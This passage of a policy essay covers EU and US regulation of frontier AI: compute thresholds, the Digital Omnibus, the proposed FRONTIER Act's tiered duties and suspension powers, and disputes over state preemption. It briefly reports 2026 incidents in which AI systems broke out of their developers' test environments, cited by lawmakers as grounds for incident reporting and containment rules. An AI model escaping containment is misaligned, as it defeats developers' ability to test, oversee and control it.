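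### What Europe changed

Europeans made a similar argument about competing with the United States and China. In July 2025, more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause major parts of the AI Act for two years. The European Commission refused to delay the duties on general-purpose models, which took effect that August.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications that would postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It would also extend some relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. The proposal did not change the 10^25 threshold, which was still in force in December 2026.

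The Commission's 2025 guidelines did more to help developers near a compute threshold. An early version suggested treating models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP as general-purpose, and the final text raised the figure to 10^23. The Commission acknowledged that compute is an imperfect proxy but considered it the most suitable one available. The objection to using compute was therefore at most a supporting reason for the guidelines, and it had no visible role in the Omnibus.

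### How much burden the repeals removed

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the federal rules had hardly burdened anyone. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules under Biden's order. It expected them to cover no more than 15 companies and to take about 5,000 hours of work a year in total. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would need

5,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 333 hours

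or about a sixth of one employee's year. The department never completed the rule. The Diffusion Rule's licensing requirements ended before anyone had to comply, and the federal government had no other training-compute threshold to repeal.

The reply is convincing against the claim that Biden's order had paralyzed the industry. It doesn't address investors' worries about what would come next, and a government that collects reports may later add audits or licences. It also leaves out the Diffusion Rule's chip limits, which could have cost Nvidia and foreign data centres a great deal, although they were not duties triggered by training compute.

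The small burden also limits how much harm the repeals can have done, because reporting to the government does not make a model safe. The government lost a regular source of information about the largest training runs, and Congress began trying to replace it a year and a half later.

### Federal proposals after the incidents of 2026

Federal policy began to change before most of the public reports of AI systems escaping their tests. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In early June, Trump signed an order asking some AI companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release, according to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The reviews were voluntary, but the same administration had earlier repealed a requirement to share test results.

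Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call. The draft combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On July 23, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

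One of them, the Republican Erin Houchin, connected the bill to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. Such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", she said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill's June draft predates these events, but they gave its supporters a concrete case for mandatory reporting.

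The sponsors kept the competitiveness argument and drew a different conclusion from it. Obernolte said that clear national rules would help the United States remain the global leader in AI, and his Republican colleague Scott Franklin stressed that the bill would cover only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). They also kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. Above it, the bill sorts developers by their finances over the previous three years:

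| Developer above 10^26 operations | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Follow a published safety framework; yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

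The Commerce Department could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. Rep. Trahan's office describes fines of up to $10 million a day for violating such an order. These powers go well beyond Biden's order, yet two Republicans joined Obernolte in sponsoring the bill. Republican opposition to the 2023 rules evidently did not reflect a settled objection to compute thresholds.

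Section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reflects the objection to compute. Under it, a Commerce official would review the threshold at least every two years and take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But the official could only raise the threshold, even though Heim and Koessler pointed out that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. The sponsors addressed the complaint about outdated numbers in the way that suits industry, but did not fix the problem that DeepSeek had exposed.

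### Preemption as of December 2026

Congress had passed no law displacing the state frontier laws by early December. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The executive branch kept trying to override state laws without Congress. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

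Supporters of a single federal law disagree about how strict it should be. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had helped to defeat the 2025 moratorium, called for "one federal rulebook for AI", but her draft would impose a duty of care on developers, according to Biometric Update. That could burden developers more than SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It would preserve general laws, rules for people who use or deploy AI, and protections for children. On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a revised summary that called for "floor preemption". This would let state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast explains. The same day,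 three other members of Congress released an outline of what the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs called "sweeping, bipartisan AI safety legislation".

It may be hard to tell which law protects people more. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would require audits of developers with much less revenue if they spent $1 billion on AI over three years. A company with $600 million in revenue and $500 million in AI spending would need an audit only under the Illinois law, while a new laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending would need one only under the federal law. A court would have to decide whether to compare whole laws, single provisions or their effects on each developer.

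The choice also affects who could correct the compute threshold. Under the July bill, only Congress could lower it, not the Commerce Department, and states probably could not extend the same duties to efficient models below 10^26 operations. With floor preemption, California could adopt a threshold of 10^25, or a test of capabilities, if it decided that the federal law did not cover some dangerous models.
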